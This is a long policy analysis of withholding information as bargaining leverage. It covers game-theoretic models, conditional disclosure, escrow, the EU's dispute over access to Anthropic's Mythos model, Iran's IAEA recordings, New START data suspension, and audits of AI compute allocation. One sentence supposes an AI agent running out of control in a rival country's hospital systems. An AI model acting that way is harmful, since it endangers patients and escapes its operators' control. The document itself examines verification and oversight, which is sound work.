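Schelling stresses that a threat gives the other side a choice only if it comes with a believable assurance that giving in will end the pressure, and he notes that ordinary blackmailers also have trouble providing one. A party that makes a concession to get one report has shown that it is willing to concede, and the withholder can demand another concession for the next one. The withholder worries about releasing the information first, because it can't take the information back if the other side then fails to make the concession.

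Whether silence counts as a violation depends largely on the agreement. A provider can hardly bargain with the EU's AI Office over a training compute figure that the provider must hand over on request, whereas a signatory of the White House Accord breaks no promise by withholding its chip count. Even when silence is lawful, the other side has reason to suspect bad news, because a party with good news would usually disclose it (the unravelling argument).

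### An example with numbers

Suppose that A and B send each other monthly reports on compute. A stops sending its reports and says it won't resume until B makes a concession. B values the reports at 5 a month. If B believes A will withhold them for six months, it expects to lose 30 by refusing and 20 by conceding, so it should concede.

But B will stop reporting as well. A values B's reports at 4 a month, so it would lose 24 over the six months. It would lose another 10 from the suspicion its silence would arouse, for a total of 34. The concession is worth only 25 to A, so A would be worse off even if six months of silence won the concession. If B can work this out, it will wait for A to give up. The threat is empty, though it may still succeed if B doesn't know how much A relies on B's reports.

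A shorter silence doesn't help. For a silence of T months,

B yields only if 5T > 20, so T must be more than 4

A gains only if 4T + 10 < 25, so T must be less than 3.75

No length of time meets both requirements.

Now suppose A has satellites, informants or good market data, and would lose only 1 a month without B's reports. A would then lose 6 + 10 = 16 from six months of silence, less than the 25 it would gain from the concession, so its threat is credible. A would profit from any silence shorter than 15 months, and B would yield to a threat of more than 4 months.

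B can protect itself in the same way. If B's own sources reduce the value of A's reports to 3 a month, B loses 18 over six months without them and has no reason to give up 20 to make them resume. So the party with better independent intelligence has more leverage and is harder to pressure. This is a problem for any agreement meant to inform a weaker party, since that party loses the most when the reports stop.

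### Why stored records make a better lever

A developer that stops sharing information can still store its allocation records, test transcripts and logs and hand them over later. But if an outside evaluator doesn't get to watch a training run as it happens, or a sensor doesn't measure a data center's power use during that time, nobody can recover the missing observations.

If B's six months of data are live, each month that A withholds them removes 5 of the 30 that B could save by yielding. After two months only 20 is left, which equals what B would lose by conceding, and from then on B does better to go without the rest. If A stores the records and they remain as useful as when they were new, B can still gain 30 by yielding in the third month or the sixth, because it would also receive the backlog. A could also keep the backlog after the six months and continue bargaining with it.

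AI data usually lose some value as they age, because models and clusters change quickly. If a late report is worth half as much as an on-time one, the amount B can save falls by 2.5 a month and reaches 20 after four months. That still gives A twice as long as it would have with live data.

Withholding live data is better suited to deterring a government than to winning concessions after the data stop. A government that knows it would permanently lose its view of a training run has a strong reason not to provoke a cutoff. Once the cutoff begins, the government loses more information every day, and no concession can recover it.

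### Revealing only if the other side does

A party that fears exploitation could offer to reveal its information only if the other side does the same. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of committing to a conditional choice to Schelling's 1956 paper on bargaining. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), the commitment covers what a party does and what it reveals.

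The paper's main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes how to divide it, and if Country 2 rejects the offer, they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. It knows that Country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, but not which one. A surprise attack on the right place would leave Country 1 better off, but an attack on the wrong place would hurt it more than the right one would help, so it won't attack if both places are equally likely.

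As in Fearon's account of war, a country with a strong army can't safely prove its strength, because inspectors assessing the army would also find a weak point. The country therefore keeps inspectors out. If its rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the rival makes a low offer, the country rejects it, and they go to war. An AI developer is in a similar position if the tests that would prove its model's strength would also show a rival how to attack or copy the model.

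Conditional disclosure solves this by letting Country 2 admit the inspectors only if Country 1 has already bound itself to a fair split and to leaving the weak point alone. The theorem behind this solution makes strong assumptions:

1. A party can stay silent, but it can't disclose anything false.
2. Each party can bind itself in advance to a device, such as a program, that decides what it will do and what it will reveal after reading the other parties' devices.
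3. The parties start from the same odds about what private information each might have.
4. They share a trustworthy source of random signals, so that they can coordinate their actions.

Under these assumptions, any achievable outcome can be reached in equilibrium if it gives each party at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it. In equilibrium, no party gains by changing only its own device. These outcomes include efficient ones, where no party could do better without another doing worse. Each device discloses its party's information and carries out its part of the agreement if the other devices are the agreed ones. If a party uses a different device, the other parties' devices punish it and disclose nothing to it, because the punishment may work only if that party remains uncertain about what the others know.

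"I reveal if you reveal" has an obvious problem, since each side may wait for the other. The theorem avoids this by having each device check the identity of the other device rather than its decision. That is brittle, because a device from another developer might behave just as well and still fail the check. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that simulate one another. With a small probability ε, a program discloses without checking, which stops the simulations from going on forever. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most

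δ = u × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where u is the largest payoff anyone can get in the game. If ε is 1 percent, the limit is about 2 percent of u. For two players, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, the program closely resembles an earlier one by Caspar Oesterheld, with the agreed action in place of cooperation and the harshest punishment in place of defection.

Sharing a program could expose the secrets inside it. One proposed solution is a secure box in which copies of two AI agents read each other's code and report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tries to send out information that the other agent's device withheld, the box deletes its contents.

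DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem shows that private information need not prevent an efficient agreement if the parties can make their disclosures conditional. But a very lopsided deal can also be an equilibrium, so a party with more leverage may still get most of the benefit. DiGiovanni and Clifton also acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires.

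### Escrow, staged exchange and penalties

Ordinary contracts can provide some of this. In an escrow, A deposits each report with a third party on the due date, and the third party releases it to B once B has met its own obligations. B no longer has to trust A to deliver after B makes a concession, and A doesn't have to give B the report before B meets its obligations. If the contract fixes the terms of release, A also can't add a new demand later.

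Escrow requires a holder whom both sides trust, which the United States and China would struggle to find. Stephenson and colleagues propose tamper-proof programs for inventors and investors, which could hold the information without human discretion. They find that if the information is worth too much for the hardware to protect all of it, disclosing part of it is still better than disclosing none. They also show that spending caps and minimum standards for accepting a deal preserve most of the benefit when the programs make mistakes.

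A cheaper tool is the cryptographic commitment scheme, which *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines as a two-phase protocol. The sender first gives the recipient a string that fixes the content of a record without revealing anything about it. Later the sender provides a key, and the recipient can check that the record it opens is the original. A developer could send such a string every month during a dispute, so that it couldn't rewrite its records before releasing them. The scheme can't show that the original record was true or force the sender to provide the key.

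Companies already separate the storage of data from access to it. In November 2026 Anthropic began letting business customers of its Mythos and Fable models keep 30 days of prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic runs occasional automated checks for signs of cyberattacks and gets an alert if they find a problem, but it says it can't see the related data. The customer under scrutiny holds the records, so this isn't a true escrow.

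In a staged exchange, the parties divide the information into installments and take turns. If A and B swap one report a month, a party that takes the other's report without sending its own gains one report but loses all the later ones. This deterrent fails at the last installment, because there are no later reports to lose. An agreement with no fixed end avoids that problem.

The parties may also disagree about whether a report was good enough. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) treats the sharing of security information as a repeated game, where the prospect of future cooperation keeps the parties honest. Each party's private assessments help determine the others' future payoffs but not its own, so it gains nothing by giving a false one. An AI agreement could apply this principle by not letting a party collect money or skip its own reports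 just because it calls the other side's report inadequate.

A fixed penalty for each missed report changes the bargaining directly. In the version of the example where A's threat was credible, A gained 25 − 16 = 9 from six months of silence, so penalties totaling more than 9 would make the silence unprofitable. If B receives the money, a total above 10 also reduces B's loss from the silence to less than the concession's cost of 20, so B has no reason to give in. The penalty must be large compared with the concessions that a party might want, because a company that could escape a costly regulation by missing six reports would willingly pay 10.

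### What AI developers and states could hold back

Withholding allocation reports would be a fairly good way to put pressure on a counterpart, because the reports remain useful if released later and outsiders have little other evidence of how a company divides its compute. Withholding test results is less effective once a model is on sale, because anyone with access can run similar tests, though not necessarily with the same elicitation. Outsiders can't run such tests on a model that a company uses only internally.

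Incident details would be among the most valuable things to withhold, because the victim of a break-in needs to know quickly what the attacker took and how. They would also be among the most dangerous to bargain with, because a developer that asked for a concession before sharing them would look like an accomplice and, in many places, would miss a legal deadline for reporting. States may have a little more room to bargain, because the channel between Washington and Beijing has no public rule on what an alert must contain.

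Model access lets the other side produce its own information, so it can be worth more than any report. But it loses value quickly when competitors release similar models or the developer releases a better one.

### The dispute over European access to Mythos

The closest thing to a public test of this leverage in AI is the European Commission's attempt to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to about 40 partner organizations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, under Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute also got access, but no EU body did.

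By early May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without gaining access to its Mythos model. According to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had to be transparent and that the matter was less about access than about the EU's laws on such risks. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the EU its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which gave the Commission a partial substitute and made Anthropic's refusal look worse.

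The refusal had several possible explanations other than bargaining. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. It also quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He said that Britain's institute had a track record, while the EU's AI Office was unproven.

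In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. But it had told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. A company that needs such permission can't credibly promise to release a model in return for a concession, because the government controls the release.

Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the talks then turned to how ENISA could use Mythos securely. Anthropic also set security requirements for the 150 further companies it invited in June, so any such requirements for ENISA look more like conditions for safe use than a concession sought from the EU. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. That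 access could have been a concession, but nobody reported that Anthropic had demanded it.

In June the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos. On 1 July the Commission said the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

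The Commission made the only open threat. In May, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed". It received access in September, but Washington had eased its restrictions in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

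The better examples of withholding something to win a concession are nuclear, such as Iran's surveillance recordings and the data that the United States and Russia stopped exchanging under New START. There is no clear case in AI so far, and no published account of the Mythos dispute shows Anthropic or the American government withholding the model to win a concession from the EU.

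## Data held back in nuclear agreements: Iran and New START

In February 2021 Iran let cameras keep running at its nuclear sites but refused to hand over the recordings until the United States lifted its sanctions. Two years later Russia stopped sending the United States the data it owed under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. The United States responded by withholding its own data. All three governments withheld information openly, and none got what it wanted.

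### Iran's recordings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored Iran under two sets of rules. A safeguards agreement in force since 1974 obliges Iran to account for its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The 2015 nuclear deal added further monitoring, including surveillance of the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and from May 2019 Iran dropped its commitments one after another.

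According to The Iran Primer, the decisive step came on 1 December 2020, when Iran's parliament ordered the government to enrich more uranium and suspend the extra inspections. The act's title, "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests", made clear that Iran wanted sanctions lifted. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned Iran on 11 February 2021 that the agency might never recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work. On 21 February, he and the Iranians agreed on a temporary arrangement of up to three months.

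The IAEA's next *Verification and monitoring* report (2021) confirms that under this arrangement the agency's equipment kept recording, but its inspectors couldn't see the results. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, set the kind of deadline Schelling recommends. He said on state television that Iran would delete the recordings and remove the cameras if sanctions were still in place after three months. Asked why he had chosen three months, he said that the IAEA reports every three months, according to IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021).

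The two sides soon disagreed about who held the recordings. World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding until 24 June* (2021) reports that, when they extended the arrangement, Grossi said the data would stay in the agency's custody at each site. Iran's envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, told state media that the data were in Iran's possession, according to RFE/RL. Both statements could be true if the recordings were on sealed memory cards in Iranian buildings, but only Iran could decide whether inspectors ever watched them.

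Iran let the June deadline pass without renewing the arrangement. World Nuclear News' *Iran-IAEA cooperation unclear as 'technical understanding' expires* reports that the speaker of parliament then declared that the agency would never get the recordings. But the cameras stayed up. Global Issues' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021) reports that in September, with Grossi's confidence in the record falling, he and the Iranians reached another monitoring deal and kept discussing how to change the memory cards. Iran had not carried out a threat it had tied to a deadline, which probably made its next threat less credible. In Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*, an Iranian envoy later repeated that the agency would get the data only if the 2015 deal was fully restored.

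On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (Gambrell, 2022) reports that Iran switched off two monitoring devices that day and began removing 27 cameras the next. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that the loss would be a "fatal blow" to the nuclear deal unless the parties restored the monitoring within three to four weeks, but they didn't restore it.

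Iran's leverage was limited partly because it withheld the recordings from an agency that had no sanctions to lift. This put pressure on the United States only indirectly, through American worries about what the inspectors couldn't see. Taking down the cameras reduced Iran's leverage further, because it then accumulated no new recordings to offer.

### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors have continuity of knowledge when they can account for an item at every moment since they last verified it, either by watching it themselves or by using seals, cameras and records they trust. To get the current total, they need only take the last count, add what Iran has produced since, and subtract what it has used up or broken. A gap in the record makes the amount produced uncertain.

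Suppose inspectors count 1,000 centrifuges and then lose sight of a workshop that can make 100 a month. Ten months later, Iran could have between 1,000 and 2,000. If it shows inspectors 1,400, they can confirm that many but can't rule out another 600 elsewhere. Resuming monitoring doesn't remove the uncertainty, because every later count starts from the same uncertain figure. Recordings of the workshop were worth bargaining over because they would have shown how many centrifuges it made.

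In May 2025, before the first war, the IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and two of their main components, and about its heavy water and uranium concentrate. It added that restoring this knowledge "will not be possible".

The IAEA also lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium after June 2025, but its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes that loss as something to address urgently rather than as permanent, presumably because inspectors have a recent figure to compare with. They estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, and they had verified all but 8 kg of it. If Iran presented the containers, inspectors could weigh and sample them. However, the gaps in knowledge about centrifuges and uranium make each other worse, since a country with unknown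 centrifuges could also have enriched uranium that was never in the estimate.

### After the attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met.

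Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections could restart, and inspectors returned to several undamaged sites. But European governments had already moved to bring back UN sanctions, partly because Iran, which had begun withholding data to get sanctions lifted, hadn't resumed full cooperation or accounted for its uranium. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press story, says Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement because those sanctions returned. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution against it.

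The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that satellite images from February 2026 showed vehicles coming and going at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to go in, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By June inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the new attacks, and they couldn't give the size, composition or location of the uranium stockpile.

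This was still the position in November. In a report dated the 13th, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The Iranian outlet Tabnak published a Persian text of the restricted report in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), and correctly stressed that the report doesn't prove any diversion. However, only Iran could settle the matter. The board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

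### Was Iran bargaining or hiding something?

The 2021 arrangement looks like bargaining. Iran said what it wanted in return for the camera recordings, set a deadline, and preserved the recordings so that it could hand them over. If it had only wanted to hide its workshops, it could have taken the cameras down in February 2021.

Inspectors verified the most alarming change in Iran's nuclear program even though the recordings were out of reach. This weakens the main evidence for a cover-up, which is that the program advanced during that period. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent on 17 April 2021, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent and close to the 90 percent that a bomb needs. Inspectors confirmed this within days because they still had regular access to the enrichment plants under the older safeguards agreement. Iran had also started enriching to 20 percent in January, before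 it withheld anything.

The missing recordings could have covered the manufacture of centrifuges. In 2022, Grossi warned that without cameras Iran could build centrifuges and move them to unknown places, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). There is no public evidence that Iran did so, but that means little because the best evidence would have come from the cameras.

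An honest bargainer that withholds records would keep them under neutral seal. Iran came fairly close to meeting this test until June 2022, when it failed by removing the International Atomic Energy Agency's equipment. It did so a day after the agency's censure, which suggests retaliation more than a long-planned cover-up, though the removal would have served either purpose.

A third explanation, since June 2025, is that Iran fears being bombed. Iran argues that it doesn't have to submit to full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and it accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for strikes. A government that thinks this way wouldn't reveal where its uranium is in return for modest sanctions relief, because the information could be used to choose targets. It is like the country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, which can't let inspectors in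 without exposing its weak point. This explanation is convincing for the bombed sites but weaker for research facilities that the attacks didn't hit.

### Russia suspends New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries checked each other through on-site inspections, a full data exchange every March and September, ongoing notifications about individual weapons, and telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight.

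Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the US State Department concluded that their absence threatened its ability to verify the limit on Russian warheads. On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation but would respect the treaty's limits. His stated reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), was that Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine.

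Russia's suspension of New START was more a grievance than an offer. Putin seems to have wanted the West to support Ukraine less, but he didn't say how much less would get Russia to resume sharing data. American officials replied that this wouldn't change their support. As an attempt at compellence, the suspension was badly designed because it had no deadline and Washington couldn't tell what would count as compliance.

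The United States stopped sending its half-yearly data in March. On 1 June it also stopped notifying Russia about the status and location of its missiles and launchers, withheld telemetry, barred inspections on its territory and revoked visas. Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia's violation of New START* (2023) reports that Washington justified ending the notifications by pointing out that Russia had already stopped sending its own. The United States demanded only that Russia return to the treaty, but American officials had met the Russians the week before and Moscow had "refused to change" course, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

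The American decision to withhold data in response probably did Russia little harm. Washington kept publishing its totals for the treaty's main limits, though the State Department (2023) described these as a small portion of what it was withholding. Russia also has its own satellites, and it knew before it suspended the treaty that it might lose the American data.

The case for a cover-up is weaker for New START than for Iran. The United States and Russia both said they were still observing the limits, and Russia had an obvious wartime motive for refusing inspections. President Trump later claimed the treaty was being "grossly violated", but he could have meant the missing data and inspections as easily as extra warheads. Outsiders couldn't check Russia's promise to respect the warhead limit, because Russia had suspended the inspections that would have tested it.

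### Countermeasures and material breach

Normally a state that stops doing what a treaty requires is breaking the law. A countermeasure is an exception, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take against another state that has wronged it first. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions in 2001. The injured state must:

1. be responding to an actual breach;
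2. aim to make the other state comply, and not to punish it;
3. call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate;
4. keep its response in proportion to the injury;
5. as far as possible, choose measures that allow it to resume its own obligations later, and stop once the other side complies.

The State Department followed this pattern closely. In *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), it called Russia's suspension "legally invalid", which meant Russia was still bound by the treaty and in breach of it. In a related statement, the State Department (2023) described its measures as "proportionate, reversible" and intended to induce Russia to comply. It said it had notified Russia in advance and would resume full implementation if Russia did.

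Withholding this data is "reversible" only in a limited sense. The United States could resume its reports at any time, and it could hand over old databases and telemetry if it had kept them. But a notice that a missile has moved is useful mainly while the missile is still at the reported location, so a year's backlog would be of little use to Russia.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out a separate doctrine, material breach. If one party to a two-party treaty repudiates it or violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. The United States could plausibly have argued that inspections and data were essential to New START. But suspending the treaty on that ground would have weakened its claim that Russia was still bound. Countermeasures let it withhold the same information while insisting that the treaty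 remained in force.

Iran also had a legal argument, but only for part of what it stopped. In 2019 it cited two paragraphs of the nuclear deal that, on its reading, allowed it to cut back its commitments when sanctions returned. The IAEA answered that the safeguards agreement, which Iran can't suspend on its own, has no comparable provision. So Iran could arguably bargain with the extra cameras, but not with the basic accounting for its uranium.

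### What Russia and the United States now know

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but that Trump didn't take up the offer and wanted a treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, argued that extending the treaty wouldn't have helped the United States because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia had already suspended inspections, so an extension would have preserved much less of the treaty.

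The United States and Russia both said in February that talks should start soon. In August, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Putin, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but their agreement did not restore inspections or data exchanges.

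Six half-yearly data exchanges were due between Russia's suspension and the treaty's end. Each government now relies on its own intelligence and on whatever the other publishes. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that independent experts estimate each arsenal at roughly 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 deployed. The deployed figure doesn't show a violation, because the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The number of warheads on a particular missile is much harder to learn from a distance than these totals.

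Inspectors could rebuild most of this knowledge. If they returned next year, they could open a missile chosen at short notice and count its warheads as accurately as if no inspections had been missed. They would never learn whether Russia had exceeded the limit in 2024, but a planner worried about an attack cares mostly about the current number of warheads.

### What carries over to compute and models

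If a company withholds its chip inventory for a year and then lets an auditor in, the auditor can still count the chips in its declared data centers, just as inspectors can recount warheads. Chips elsewhere are harder to account for, as with Iran's centrifuges, because the gap in the record leaves later inspectors unsure how many the company acquired. Sales records might fill part of that gap, since most leading AI chips come from a few manufacturers, whereas Iran made its centrifuges in its own workshops.

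Reports on how a company used its chips are much closer to the missing Iranian recordings. At the rate worked out earlier, 25,000 H100s complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under twelve days, so a three-month gap is long enough for seven consecutive runs of that size. An auditor who arrives afterward finds the same 25,000 chips whether they trained seven models or served customers. The models are files, which a company can copy or keep off its premises, and showing one doesn't prove there are no others. Unless somebody else measured the work as it happened, the owner's records may be the only evidence left.

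Where records are stored therefore matters more than it did under New START. Iran could bargain with recordings from the inspectors' own equipment because they never left the country. A developer whose logs stay in its own building could do the same, even if it had sent the other side cryptographic commitments to those logs. Preventing this would require sending copies outside the developer's control while a run was still under way, perhaps to an escrow holder.

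Countermeasures apply less well to AI agreements. They are available to states with legal obligations to each other, but the public US-China understandings on AI contain no duty to report compute, so neither government would need a legal justification for withholding that data. Companies can't use countermeasures against a regulator.

If the two governments did agree to exchange compute reports, New START would be a good model for keeping warnings out of a dispute. The United States continued to notify Russia before launching ballistic missiles even after June 2023, because separate agreements required it. A separate agreement could also cover alerts about AI incidents. A government retaliating over a missing compute report would then still have to warn the other if one of its AI agents was out of control in the other's hospital systems.

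## Checking the use of declared compute

Counting declared chips doesn't show what they were used for, so an inspector also needs evidence of the computations they ran. Most of that evidence belongs to the company under inspection.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND think tank, divide the problem into claims that inspectors can check separately. For chips that a party has declared, there are three:

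1. The declared work happened as described. The company trained the models it lists with the code and data it lists, and those models produced the outputs it says they produced.
2. The models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test.
3. The chips did no work that the declaration leaves out.

A company can report one training run accurately and still hide another. Suppose a cluster spends ten days training a model that the company declares and twenty days training one that it doesn't mention. An inspector who checks only the declared run will find nothing wrong with it, so somebody also has to account for the other twenty days.

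Baker and colleagues add that a party must have no hidden chips elsewhere, and they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. They also point out that even a verified count of operations may be the wrong thing to limit.

### How a compute allocation report works

The most detailed scheme for companies is verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute and auditors check the report. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development without switching off the chips depends on something like it, because a company could use chips the auditors weren't watching to break almost any rule. Larsen and Dean set out a procedure for it a week later.

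The company first logs every job on its chips, recording the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log includes the code and datasets and identifies any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a model answering requests, it includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is used for training. The company attaches transcripts except where it has promised a customer not to keep any. For those customers, an auditor would see how much work the model did but not what the work was.

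The company then converts its different chips into H100-equivalents, and the conversion rate can change the share of compute that counts as research. Suppose a company serves customers on 100,000 H100s and does research on 100,000 newer chips. Research takes 67 percent of its compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 75 percent if each counts as three. Both rates might be defensible, since a new chip can be twice as fast at one kind of work and three times as fast at another. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their rates. An agreement should also fix the rates in advance, or a company near its limit will find reasons to revise them.

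Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, which covers spare chips, downtime and new racks that aren't in use yet.

Larsen and Dean give an example of the result, together with a version in which the company has moved compute out of capabilities research:

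| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They count the traffic that feeds training toward capabilities, which brings the capabilities totals to 66 and 20 percent.

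The company publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, in which the heaviest users of compute are the likeliest to appear. If a share f of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, the chance that a sample of k projects includes at least one culprit is about

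1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

A random sample of 30 projects has a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project if 10 percent of the category is mislabeled, and a 45 percent chance if 2 percent is. A reader would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from the company's own description of it.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first include the report in the safety framework they publish under California's SB 53, then move it to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying. It would do less against a conspiracy the leadership didn't know about.

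Anthropic has already made a somewhat similar disclosure in its share prospectus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and internal use.

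That matches the total in Larsen and Dean's example, but the prospectus counts dollars rather than chip-hours, and the 66 percent includes safety research. Anthropic says all its work draws on one pool of compute, and it hasn't published how it divides that pool. The filing does suggest that a company can separate compute for paying customers from everything else. Its accountants need that figure to calculate the cost of revenue, but they have no such reason to divide up the rest.

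Larsen and Dean would check how compute is used in order to enforce a cap on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that limiting this research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems, by a year. The cap would cut capabilities compute by more than three-quarters from the 66 percent in their example. The length of the delay depends on how far progress relies on experiments rather than ideas and on how soon the acceleration would otherwise begin, both of which are hard to estimate. Larsen and Dean aren't very confident in any single detail of the plan. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent the worst outcomes, so they would use it to put stronger rules in place.

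### How much a 6 percent error could hide

Larsen and Dean don't consider their basic procedure robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even with those incentives, but they don't specify in their summary what the 6 percent is a share of.

A company with one million H100-equivalents might report spending 15 percent of its compute on capabilities research. If the error is 6 percent of all its compute, the true share could be 21 percent, and the report would understate capabilities research by 60,000 chips. If the error is 6 percent of the capabilities figure, the share could be about 16 percent, an understatement of 9,000 chips. The first reading seems more natural for a report whose shares add up to 100 percent. A cautious negotiator should plan for it because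 it is also the worse case.

A rough calculation with round numbers gives a sense of the size. Over 90 days, or 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, 60,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak would perform

60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is nearly twice the threshold in the California and New York laws and about five times what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Even 9,000 chips would perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

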